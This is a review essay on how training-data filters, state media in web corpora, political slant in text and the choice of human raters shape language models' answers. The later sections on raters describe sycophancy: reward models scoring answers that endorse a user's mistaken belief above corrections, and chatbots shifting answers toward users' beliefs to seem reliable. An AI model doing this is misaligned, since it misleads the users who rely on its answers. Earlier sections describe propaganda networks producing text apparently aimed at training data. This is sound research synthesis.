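Web pages rarely come with facts about their authors, so Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, used the page on which many site owners introduce themselves. They collected 10.3 million sites with such a page and used software to extract each owner's interests, occupation and country. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site.

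Four of the filters were classifiers that differed only in their reference texts. The researchers asked which occupations would have the largest share of their pages kept if a builder kept only the top-scoring tenth of all pages, and which would have the largest share removed if a builder removed only the bottom tenth. An occupation that the filter treated like any other would have about 10 per cent of its pages kept in the first case and about 10 per cent removed in the second.

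| Reference texts | Most often kept | Most often removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | Correspondents (38%), game developers (37%) | Home inspectors (33%), realtors (24%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), residential property specialists (27%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |
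| Wikipedia articles | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |

Training a filter on pages linked from Reddit instead of Wikipedia keeps more text about software and less about opera, while both choices disfavor text by home inspectors. A perplexity filter and a classifier ranked topics quite differently (a correlation of 0.38) even though both were trained on Wikipedia, so the type of filter, a choice that looks purely technical, can also change which people a model learns from.

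Nobody would have chosen some of these patterns. Under one common English detector, people who called themselves Christian or Catholic were among the most likely to reach the top tenth of scores, at 32 and 31 per cent. Perhaps their pages contain more continuous English prose and fewer product names. Builders normally use such a detector only to remove pages with low scores, so the practical effect should be smaller. But a builder who learns of it has to decide whether to correct it, and that is a value choice about religion.

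The harm was clearer when pages were compared by region. Another English detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of these pages were bilingual. Others were plainly removed in error, because they were in English but full of local names that the detector misclassified as another language. Contrary to expectations, individuals' pages survived more often than those of organisations, and a country's wealth had no significant relation to its scores. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but builders apply several in a row, so the combined effect could be larger or smaller.

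### What "quality" means in recent training sets

Many recent builders have replaced the reference texts with a written instruction. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes how this works in FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 training set that others still copy. A large language model rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, following set criteria. A much smaller classifier then learns to imitate the ratings, because running the large model on billions of pages would cost too much. *OPEN-1B* (2026) kept pages that scored at least 3, roughly a quarter of the total.

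Others have adapted the idea. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring pages for their suitability for primary and grade school, then keeping the top 50 per cent and later the top 35. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which covers Portuguese models, rates text for suitability for primary to secondary school and separately for toxicity. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that an educational score classed 53 per cent of a German model's corpus as non-educational. A textbook passage on the demand for labour will probably score well on such a scale and a waiter's account of a strike badly, even if both are accurate. People have also long disagreed, on political grounds, about what belongs in a school lesson.

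Other training sets define quality differently:

- DCLM, another popular set from 2024, uses as its reference texts a mixture of machine-written instructions for assistants and highly rated answers from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five", as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains.
- The French and English text in *Gaperon* (2025) gets a low, medium or high rating on criteria that include grammar and whether the language suits its audience.
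- *CuraWeb* (2026) aims for density of knowledge, and checks how much science and engineering text survives.
- *K2-Horizon* (2026) combines three classifiers and takes the highest of their scores, so a page needs to please only one of them.
- The makers of *Olmo 3* (2025) rank pages within each topic, drop the lowest 40 per cent and repeat the best up to seven times. This stops a low-scoring topic from vanishing altogether.

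Writing style can easily sway the ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Average scores rose under all three educational classifiers tested, and between 5 and 7 per cent of the pages went from clearly failing to passing. When master's students rated 100 pages by the original criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's, although the researchers had picked pages on which rewriting made an unusually large difference. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that some translated advertisements and small talk were mistakenly getting high scores, a problem discovered after training had begun.

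Several builders acknowledge that "quality" is an unclear standard. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) calls text quality "inherently ambiguous without further specification". *propella-1* (2026) replaces the single quality score with 18 separate properties, including a page's audience, purpose and geographic relevance. Builders still have to decide which properties they want, but separating them makes that decision visible.

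### The defence from benchmarks

Many builders would reply that their own tastes don't affect which filter they choose. They train small models on the text that different filters keep, then adopt the filter whose model does best on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with known answers. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) openly defines "quality" as predicted usefulness for training, which is itself only a stand-in for benchmark performance. If benchmarks could settle which filter is best, the choice would be a matter of evidence and would fail the first condition for a value choice.

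Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on increasingly strict selections of web text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose, but the models often got worse at predicting the reference texts, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The filter had helped mainly by removing the pages least like the reference texts, and the pages it kept did not closely resemble them. The researchers concluded that what the filter measured as "quality" was closer to similarity in style or subject.

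They also tried using the ARC-Easy questions themselves as the reference texts, and this raised ARC-Easy scores the most. A builder who has already decided that school science is what matters can use evidence like this to choose a filter, but the evidence can't settle that first decision, and a different filter may do better on another benchmark. *FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that, for models trained on captioned images, keeping only English captions raised scores on Western-centric benchmarks but harmed the models' cultural understanding and their performance for poorer groups. If a benchmark has no questions about working conditions, a builder whose filter removes every union leaflet may see no change in the score.

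The best filter also depends on how much computation is available for training. Mohri and colleagues trained models of various sizes on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Small models did better with filtering, but once a model was large enough and had trained for long enough, the unfiltered text beat all five. They project that reaching this point with the whole of Common Crawl would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, so filters are still useful.

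An unfiltered sample wouldn't be neutral either, since text by people who publish more would still make up more of it. Mohri and colleagues also warn that false text that looks like good text could do harm, because a model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. They found little such text when they checked pages on astronomy, biology, genetics and world religions, but no government is known to be flooding the web with pages on those subjects.

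### Filtering for state propaganda

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps the Latvian company Tilde took to keep Russian propaganda out of the training data for TildeOpen, its model for 34 European languages. Tilde first removed websites on blocklists, including outlets under European Union sanctions, which it regards as a legal duty. It still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining text, so it used a program to sort the Russian-language pages into 200 clusters by the words that tend to occur together, and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents. Tilde did not apply this second step to any other language.

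Their main reason is that Russian law has already filtered the text. Publicly opposing the war in Ukraine can bring up to 15 years in prison, and a law of December 2022 effectively bans dissent from the state's position on LGBT rights. A Russian page that defends the invasion is therefore weak evidence for its claims, because such pages would be common whether or not the claims were true. Training does not correct for this, since a language model just learns to predict the pages. Bergmanis and colleagues also point to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to get into training data. One audit of ten chatbots found the network's false stories in about a third of responses. Leaving the text alone would have let the Russian state decide much of what the model learned about the war.

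The second step removes text by subject, so it can remove more than propaganda. Clusters of words can't separate a defence of the invasion from an exiled journalist's report on it, or a hateful page from advice for a gay teenager in Omsk. The filter may delete the best Russian-language answers to the propaganda along with the propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues concede that they risk losing social and cultural nuance, for instance from forums. They justify singling out Russian by saying that the other languages come from places where people can express a range of views. That claim needs checking for each language. Turkish, for example, is one of the 34, and press-freedom groups have long criticised the Turkish government's control of the media.

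A Russian official could use the same method to delete "Western propaganda", and might describe it in much the same words. The two cases would still differ, because whether a country imprisons people for disagreeing is a question of fact. But the facts don't determine how many honest pages to give up to keep out a dishonest one, or which topics to filter, so these are value choices. Someone who most fears helping a military aggressor will accept a heavier loss than someone who most fears silencing Russian dissidents. A religious conservative in Riga might support the filter on the war and object to the one on LGBT topics. Tilde has at least published its choices, although a person using a chatbot that another company builds on TildeOpen may never hear of them.

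Two gentler options would have been to judge sources within each topic, or to keep the disputed pages and add more writing by Russian exiles. Bergmanis and colleagues could not compare these options because training a second model would have cost too much. They also have not tested the finished model for political bias, so nobody knows how much the missing 5 per cent changed its answers about the war.

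## How the slant of source text reaches a model's answers

Tilde deleted Russian propaganda from its training text because it expected the propaganda to affect the model's answers. Slanted text is fairly easy to find in published training sets, but showing that a model would have answered differently without it is much harder, because few people can afford to train a large model twice.

### What governments publish and crawlers collect

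Governments that run news outlets usually want as many readers as possible, so they tend to make the articles free, and web crawlers can easily collect free articles. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much of this material ends up in FineWeb, a widely used pair of training sets that covers English and over a thousand other languages. They define state media broadly enough to include public broadcasters like the BBC, and use an outside database to identify the outlets that governments control. They found 118 million articles. State media's share of all pages varies enormously by language:

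| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The share is only 1 per cent in Russian and 0.2 per cent in Chinese, because those languages have so much other text. It is also low in English, but controlled outlets' portion of English state media pages rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. Li and colleagues trace a jump in 2016 to a growing number of pages from controlled outlets, and another in 2024 to independent publishers blocking crawlers. The figures depend on which outlets count as controlled. In 2025 the database moved the US government's own broadcasters, including Voice of America, into that group, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025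 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the rise is from 33 to 82 per cent.

Counting pages on state outlets' own websites misses copies elsewhere. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies of how government control of the media affects chatbots, five of them about China. For the first study, they gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched for long runs of the same words in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, an open training set. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, which is 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the average rate, but the rate reached 24 per cent among documents containing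 some political keywords. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of state outlets, like the one Tilde began with, would have missed most of them.

Companies rarely publish the training text of commercial models, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in what the models had memorised. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and about as many that were typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and counted how often it completed the rest almost exactly. Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. The state phrases were therefore very probably in the models' training text. But a model's ability to complete a slogan does not show that its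 answers favour the slogan's message, and the training text might have included the slogan only because a critic quoted it.

### Left and right in the training text

Ownership records can link an outlet to a government, but most political text has no label. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to label text from the training sets of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which are public and do not overlap. From most of these sets they drew random samples of 200,000 or 500,000 documents, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and when they disagreed, the label from one designated model was used.

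| Training text | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Olmo 3, main pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, later and more filtered | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Olmo 3, pairs of better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

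Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all the training data examined. The imbalance is largest in the post-training data, although that data contains less political text overall. Olmo 3's more heavily filtered text is slightly less lopsided than its main training text, so this comparison gives no sign that quality filters created the imbalance.

The labels are imperfect. On news articles that people had already labelled, the classifier found 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones. On a small set of web documents, it found 89 and 81 per cent respectively. Ceron and colleagues conclude that they may have underestimated the left-leaning share. The classifier could also inflate that share by mislabelling neutral documents, because nearly all the documents are neutral. If it mistook one in a hundred neutral documents in Olmo 3's main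 training text for left-leaning ones, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the documents it labelled left-leaning there. As a rough check without the classifier, the researchers counted articles from news outlets with a known leaning. They found the same imbalance in the three sets where they could do this.

The "neutral" label covers recipes and football reports, but also centrist opinion and political text with no evident lean. Ceron and colleagues give the example of a text that describes a country's tax system. It may look purely informative, but a very slight change could turn it into an argument that the system is inefficient. Here the classifier drew the line between information and argument. It might label a report that found no job losses from a minimum wage rise as neutral because it states a finding, or as left-leaning because the left likes to cite such findings. If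 it labels most of these reports neutral, the training text will look more balanced. A classifier that learned from the same web may also treat whatever is common there as neutral.

### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models' answers on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and environmental protection. Another language model judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy, which gave a score for the text:

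stance of the text = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

If 300 documents support a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the score is +0.5. To score the models on the same scale from −1 to 1, the researchers asked them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, presenting each statement 2,160 times with varied wording. For each of seven pairings of a model with a training set, they calculated the correlation between the text's eight scores and the model's eight scores. The average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean that the paired scores lie exactly on a rising straight line.

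The association is strong, but it was calculated from eight points per pair, and five of the seven pairs involve versions of Olmo 3. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93. A high correlation also does not mean that a model is as slanted as its text. If all of a model's scores were twice as extreme as the text's, the correlation would still be 1.

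The larger problem is that the pre-training sets resemble each other, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. Falcon 2's answers would probably correlate almost as well with Olmo 3's training text, which Falcon 2 was not trained on. So the correlation can't separate the effect of a model's own training text from other possible causes, such as post-training by people whose views happen to resemble those common online. Ceron and colleagues agree that their result does not establish cause.

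### Changing the text

To test whether slant in the training text causes slant in a model's answers, researchers have to change the text and keep everything else the same. Waight and colleagues did this in their third study with Llama 2 13B, a small open model with very little Chinese in its original training text. They further trained copies of the model, each on one of three collections of Chinese text: government-scripted news, other news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web documents. They then gave every copy the same English-language training in how to answer questions.

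GPT-4o compared the copies' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version trained without the extra Chinese text. The copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two collections also made answers more favourable, but less so. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, both the model without extra text and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents answered that it is. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese.

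This is good evidence that the scripted text itself changed the answers, since news on the same topics had a weaker effect. It doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. The scripted articles came near the end of Llama 2's training, when text tends to have more influence, and the training data included little other Chinese text to offset them.

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to the political left and right in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*. They found 52,304 political articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI and that earlier research had placed to the right of Wikipedia. They trained one copy of the chat model Qwen3-8B on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions, with identical settings.

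Simulated users then argued with each copy for five turns about 62 political propositions. Left-wing and right-wing users defended the same positions for different reasons. For example, both might oppose a tax rise, the left-wing user because it would burden workers and the right-wing user because it would give the state too much power. A panel of language models judged whether the copy accepted the user's argument. The table shows how much more likely each copy was to accept a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's, in percentage points after statistical adjustment. It also includes Qwen3-32B, a larger model that went through the same procedure.

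| Further training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | +16.2 | +14.3 |
| Wikipedia | +13.1 | +8.6 |
| Grokipedia | −1.2 | +0.1 |

The two copies of each model differ only in which encyclopedia they were further trained on, so the choice of encyclopedia very probably caused the difference between them. The Wikipedia copy is the right comparison because further training on any encyclopedia may change a chatbot, and here even training on Wikipedia reduced the gap. The −1.2 is too close to zero to show a preference for right-wing users.

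The experiment doesn't show whether the difference came from Grokipedia's claims, its choice of sources, its tone, or the fact that an AI wrote the articles. Elbouanani and colleagues used one random seed for all their runs, and trained finished chat models on about 165 million tokens or slightly more, a tiny amount compared with pre-training. They also measured receptiveness instead of accuracy. A gap of zero means the model treats the two groups of users alike, but if one group had better arguments, a fair judge would accept more of that group's arguments.

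Source text can also affect an answer without being used in training, because many chatbots look up documents before they reply. Li and colleagues gave four models articles to consult on 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. Articles from state media made the answers agree less with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests, while articles from Wikipedia made them agree more in 7 of 8. Li and colleagues treat agreement with Wikipedia as factual accuracy, so their measure favors Wikipedia articles.

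### Asking in Chinese and in English

Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they compared answers in different languages. If Chinese training text makes answers more favourable to China's government, questions in Chinese should produce more favourable answers than the same questions in English. They put questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell which language had been used. Nine research assistants picked the more favourable answer in each pair. On questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese-language version 75.3 per cent of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance.

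When language models were the judges, the figure for China ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. A fifth study found the same pattern with questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

The sixth study covers 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of its language's speakers, so that its media could plausibly dominate the text in that language. The researchers asked about 134 questions per country in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar or the English ones were more favourable. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison.

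Press freedom is correlated with wealth and what people dare to write online, among other things. Chinese speakers may also write more favourably about China without any instruction from the state. Waight and colleagues accept that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all six together. The further-training experiment strengthens their argument by showing that scripted text can produce such an effect. But English is not a neutral reference point, so if the two languages give different pictures of the Communist Party, the English text may be too hostile, the Chinese text too flattering, or both.

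The team has since repeated parts of the work on newer models. *Cross-National Audit*, on the project's website, covers models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and again finds that answers in the local language are more favourable where the press is less free. Unlike the original study, it excludes questions that a model refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent, so its results come from a selected group of questions. *Memorization Evidence*, on the same site, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state phrases. Part of that increase could come from a change in method, since only the newer models were told to continue the text without commenting on it.

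### Pre-training text or post-training?

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that a model's tendency to favour one country over another comes mainly from post-training. They gave seven base models and their chat versions short stories about conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds as a base model to about 18 to 1 in China's favour as a chat model. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one would expect from its maker's home country.

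Post-training can add a slant, but these results don't rule out an influence from the original text. As Bladon and Bent acknowledge, a base model may have absorbed a leaning that a forced choice between A and B doesn't reveal. All seven base models also moved at least slightly towards China when the questions were in Chinese, which fits Waight and colleagues' explanation, although one hardly ever gave a valid answer. The copies of Llama 2 also answered differently from one another despite identical post-training.

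Evidence on less political preferences also points to pre-training. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked Olmo 3 to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and then reworded the requests. Of the preferences that held up best under rewording, 62 per cent matched the base model's top answer, compared with 21 per cent of those that held up worst. It isn't clear that political preferences follow the same pattern. Pre-training and post-training evidently both matter, but nobody has measured how much each contributes to a commercial model's political answers.

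### What should training text represent?

Even if builders could predict exactly how a text would affect a model, they would still have to decide which text to use. Suppose that most web pages about a proposed minimum wage rise come from business groups that oppose it, while most people support it and economists are divided. A model trained on text that mirrors what people publish would probably lean against the rise. It would probably lean towards the rise if the text mirrored public opinion, and report a disagreement if the text mirrored expert opinion.

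Mirroring what people publish gives the most weight to whoever publishes the most and leaves out publishers who block crawlers, even though it seems to require the least judgement and lets builders say that they added no opinions of their own. For Uyghur, it means taking more than a sixth of the text from state media. It also treats repetition as evidence. A person who knows that hundreds of newspapers printed the same government script will count them as one report, as Bayes's rule requires when reports are not independent. A language model learns from every copy left after the builders remove duplicates, which may include all the versions that local editors slightly reworded.

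A corpus that mirrored public belief would stop a government or a rich publisher from gaining influence by producing more text. But the builder would have to choose which public to mirror, and the citizens of one country, the chatbot's users and the whole of humanity would give very different results on religion or abortion. Majorities can also be wrong about facts, so a system meant to report what is true needs data on what most people think about wages and jobs, but shouldn't present a belief as true just because most people hold it.

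Expert opinion deserves the most weight on factual questions, because experts have usually examined more of the evidence. Deciding who counts as an expert is harder. Labour economists study employment, but trade union negotiators and café owners know things about workplaces that may not appear in the data. Experts may also share political views that have little to do with their findings, and training text that follows expert opinion closely could pass both on to a model. An economist may be able to estimate how many jobs a wage rise would eliminate, but has no special authority on whether higher pay for other workers is worth that loss.

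Ceron and colleagues ask builders to document what their training text contains, rather than include equal amounts of left-leaning and right-leaning text. They think real political neutrality is impossible, partly because giving every opinion an equal chance could mean including defenses of Nazism. Documentation would let outsiders see the choice of text, though someone would still have to make it.

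A builder could also use different standards for different questions, relying mostly on research for the effects of a wage rise and including a wide range of opinion on whether it would be fair. That seems more reasonable than using one standard for all of them, but someone would have to sort the documents, and many mix factual claims with value judgments. A union leaflet may give accurate figures for rents and wages in one paragraph and call the employer greedy in the next.

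## Raters and reward models

A rater who compares two answers about the minimum wage faces the same mixture of facts and values as someone sorting union leaflets. One answer may have better figures and the other a fairer tone, but the rater usually just picks one, and the reward model learns from many thousands of these picks. (Some reward models learn from statements marked true or false instead.)

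### From choices to scores

Most builders use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. A lead of one point gives 73 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88. Nobody can observe the scores directly, so training works backwards from the raters' choices. For each comparison, the reward model incurs a loss:

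loss = −ln P(the answer that the rater chose)

Suppose the reward model currently gives a hedged answer about wages 1 point and a plain "no" 0 points. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if a rater chooses the hedged answer, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the rater chooses the plain one. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss, so if raters chose the plain answer many times, the hedged answer's lead would shrink and eventually reverse.

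### What one score does to disagreement

Suppose that 60 per cent of raters always choose the hedged answer, because they think a flat "no" is misleading, and 40 per cent always choose the plain one, because they want a direct answer. The average loss is smallest when the formula gives the hedged answer a 60 per cent chance, which requires it to score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points higher than the plain one. The gap would be the same if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose the hedged answer six times out of ten, so nobody can tell from the scores which of the two cases produced them.

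In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the raters are or how they understood the task. They prove that with hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it would win, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up.

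The Borda count agrees with the majority when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three. Suppose the builder also shows raters a refusal to discuss the subject. The 60 per cent like the refusal least, while the 40 per cent dislike hedging so much that they would rather have a refusal.

| Answer | Against hedged | Against plain | Against refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
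| Hedged | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plain | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The plain answer now gets the highest score, although no rater has changed their mind and 60 per cent still like the hedged one best. The builder changed the result by adding an answer that no rater put first. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer a refusal to the plain answer, the plain answer's count would fall to 40 per cent and the hedged one would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport in this way.

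Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to someone. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers come from well-off families and prefer answers about things other than Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users and very bad for the few who can't afford college without a grant. No method can reliably recover the average benefit of an answer from comparisons alone, however many there are. But if strong feelings were given more weight, a small group with extreme views could dominate.

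When raters disagree about tone, caution or what matters, choosing how to count their disagreement is a value choice. When they disagree about a fact, one side is mistaken, and a reward model that follows a mistaken majority learns the error. The training procedure treats both kinds of disagreement alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to give each answer a range of possible scores. This can reveal where raters disagreed, but someone still has to decide what to do about it.

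### Who the raters are and what builders ask them

Some raters are paid contractors, and others are volunteers or ordinary users. Outsiders seldom learn much about the raters who shape commercial chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, including the instructions they give to data workers. The average overall score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the drop may come from new indicators and newly added companies, but most of the companies scored in both years also did worse. Even public sets of ratings rarely describe the people who gave them, though *Rejected Dialects* (2025) names one set, PRISM, as a notable exception.

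OpenAI has published more about its consultations with the public than about its ordinary rating work. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people on how chatbots should behave. They largely agreed with the company's written principles, and OpenAI changed some principles where they disagreed. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset from a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four answers to each of up to 20 questions, then rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add their own. For each question, the researchers made a short list of highly rated criteria that were compatible with one another.

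One of the questions came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". According to the short list, a good answer avoids personal opinions but affirms that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would agree, but a parent whose religion teaches otherwise was asking for help explaining a different belief. Another question was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted relevant Islamic context, and others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Neither request made the short list. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants, and they present the lists as a research tool, not as OpenAI's position. Anyone can read and dispute the lists, which isn't possible with a score alone.

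Builders who want a representative set of raters have to decide which differences between people to represent, and politics may not be the most important one. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compared how groups of people rank chatbots. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its rank in the whole population by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for groups based on political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55.

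Builders often check rating quality by measuring how much raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this check can miss a bias that comes from shared working conditions. For instance, if all the raters are in a hurry and choose whichever answer is quicker to read, they will agree very closely.

### Agreement and accuracy

Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. A model's tendency to give such answers is called sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models on factual questions, adding a user's mistaken belief to each. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average. When they then generated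 several new answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on that 30 to 40 per cent of questions and fell on the rest.

The researchers suggest that raters might reward a mistake because agreeing can seem kinder or because they may believe the same thing. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who writes a question also rates the answers. This bias need not help either side of an argument. A reward model that favours agreement can push a chatbot to tell a café owner that wage rises lead to job losses and a union organiser that they don't.

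The ratings themselves suggest a weaker effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to grade how far answers in three public datasets validated what the user had said. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
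|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, chosen for a study of diverse values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, part of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right, and agreeing with a correct statement isn't sycophancy. The values in the last column differ greatly between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the measured preference depends on who the raters are, which examples they see and what they are asked to judge. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters. An AI judge decided which moral claims were invalid, and people with different worldviews might dispute some of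 those labels.

The two studies are compatible, because a weak average preference can still produce a reward model that favours the wrong answer on a large minority of questions. Raters may not notice the problem. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. Better ratings might not be enough to fix it. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which a company wants its chatbot to look reliable and users are more likely to check surprising answers. The chatbot can then look more reliable by shifting its answers towards what users already believe, even if nobody rewards agreement.

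There is less evidence on how raters respond to confidence. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that they often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate, heavily hedged one because the confident answer seems more complete. This is plausible, but the paper relies on older studies and reports no new measurements. Rewarding a confident mistake is an error, but how much an accurate answer should hedge is partly a value choice.

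### Training the same model on different raters

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to questions that involved gender. Conservatives rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, and men rated them as less toxic than women did. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points.

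This is good evidence that the choice of raters affects a model's behaviour. It doesn't show that either group's model was better, since another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. If GPT-4o-mini scores emotional awareness more like the liberal raters do, their model will get higher scores. The study also didn't measure whether the answers were true.

Ali and colleagues also varied how they combined conflicting ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than taking a majority vote, and using only unanimous ratings barely reduced it. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all. Averaging and majority voting both leave one label per answer, so the difference between them can't be mainly due to the amount of data. A majority vote discards the strong objections of, say, a third of raters.

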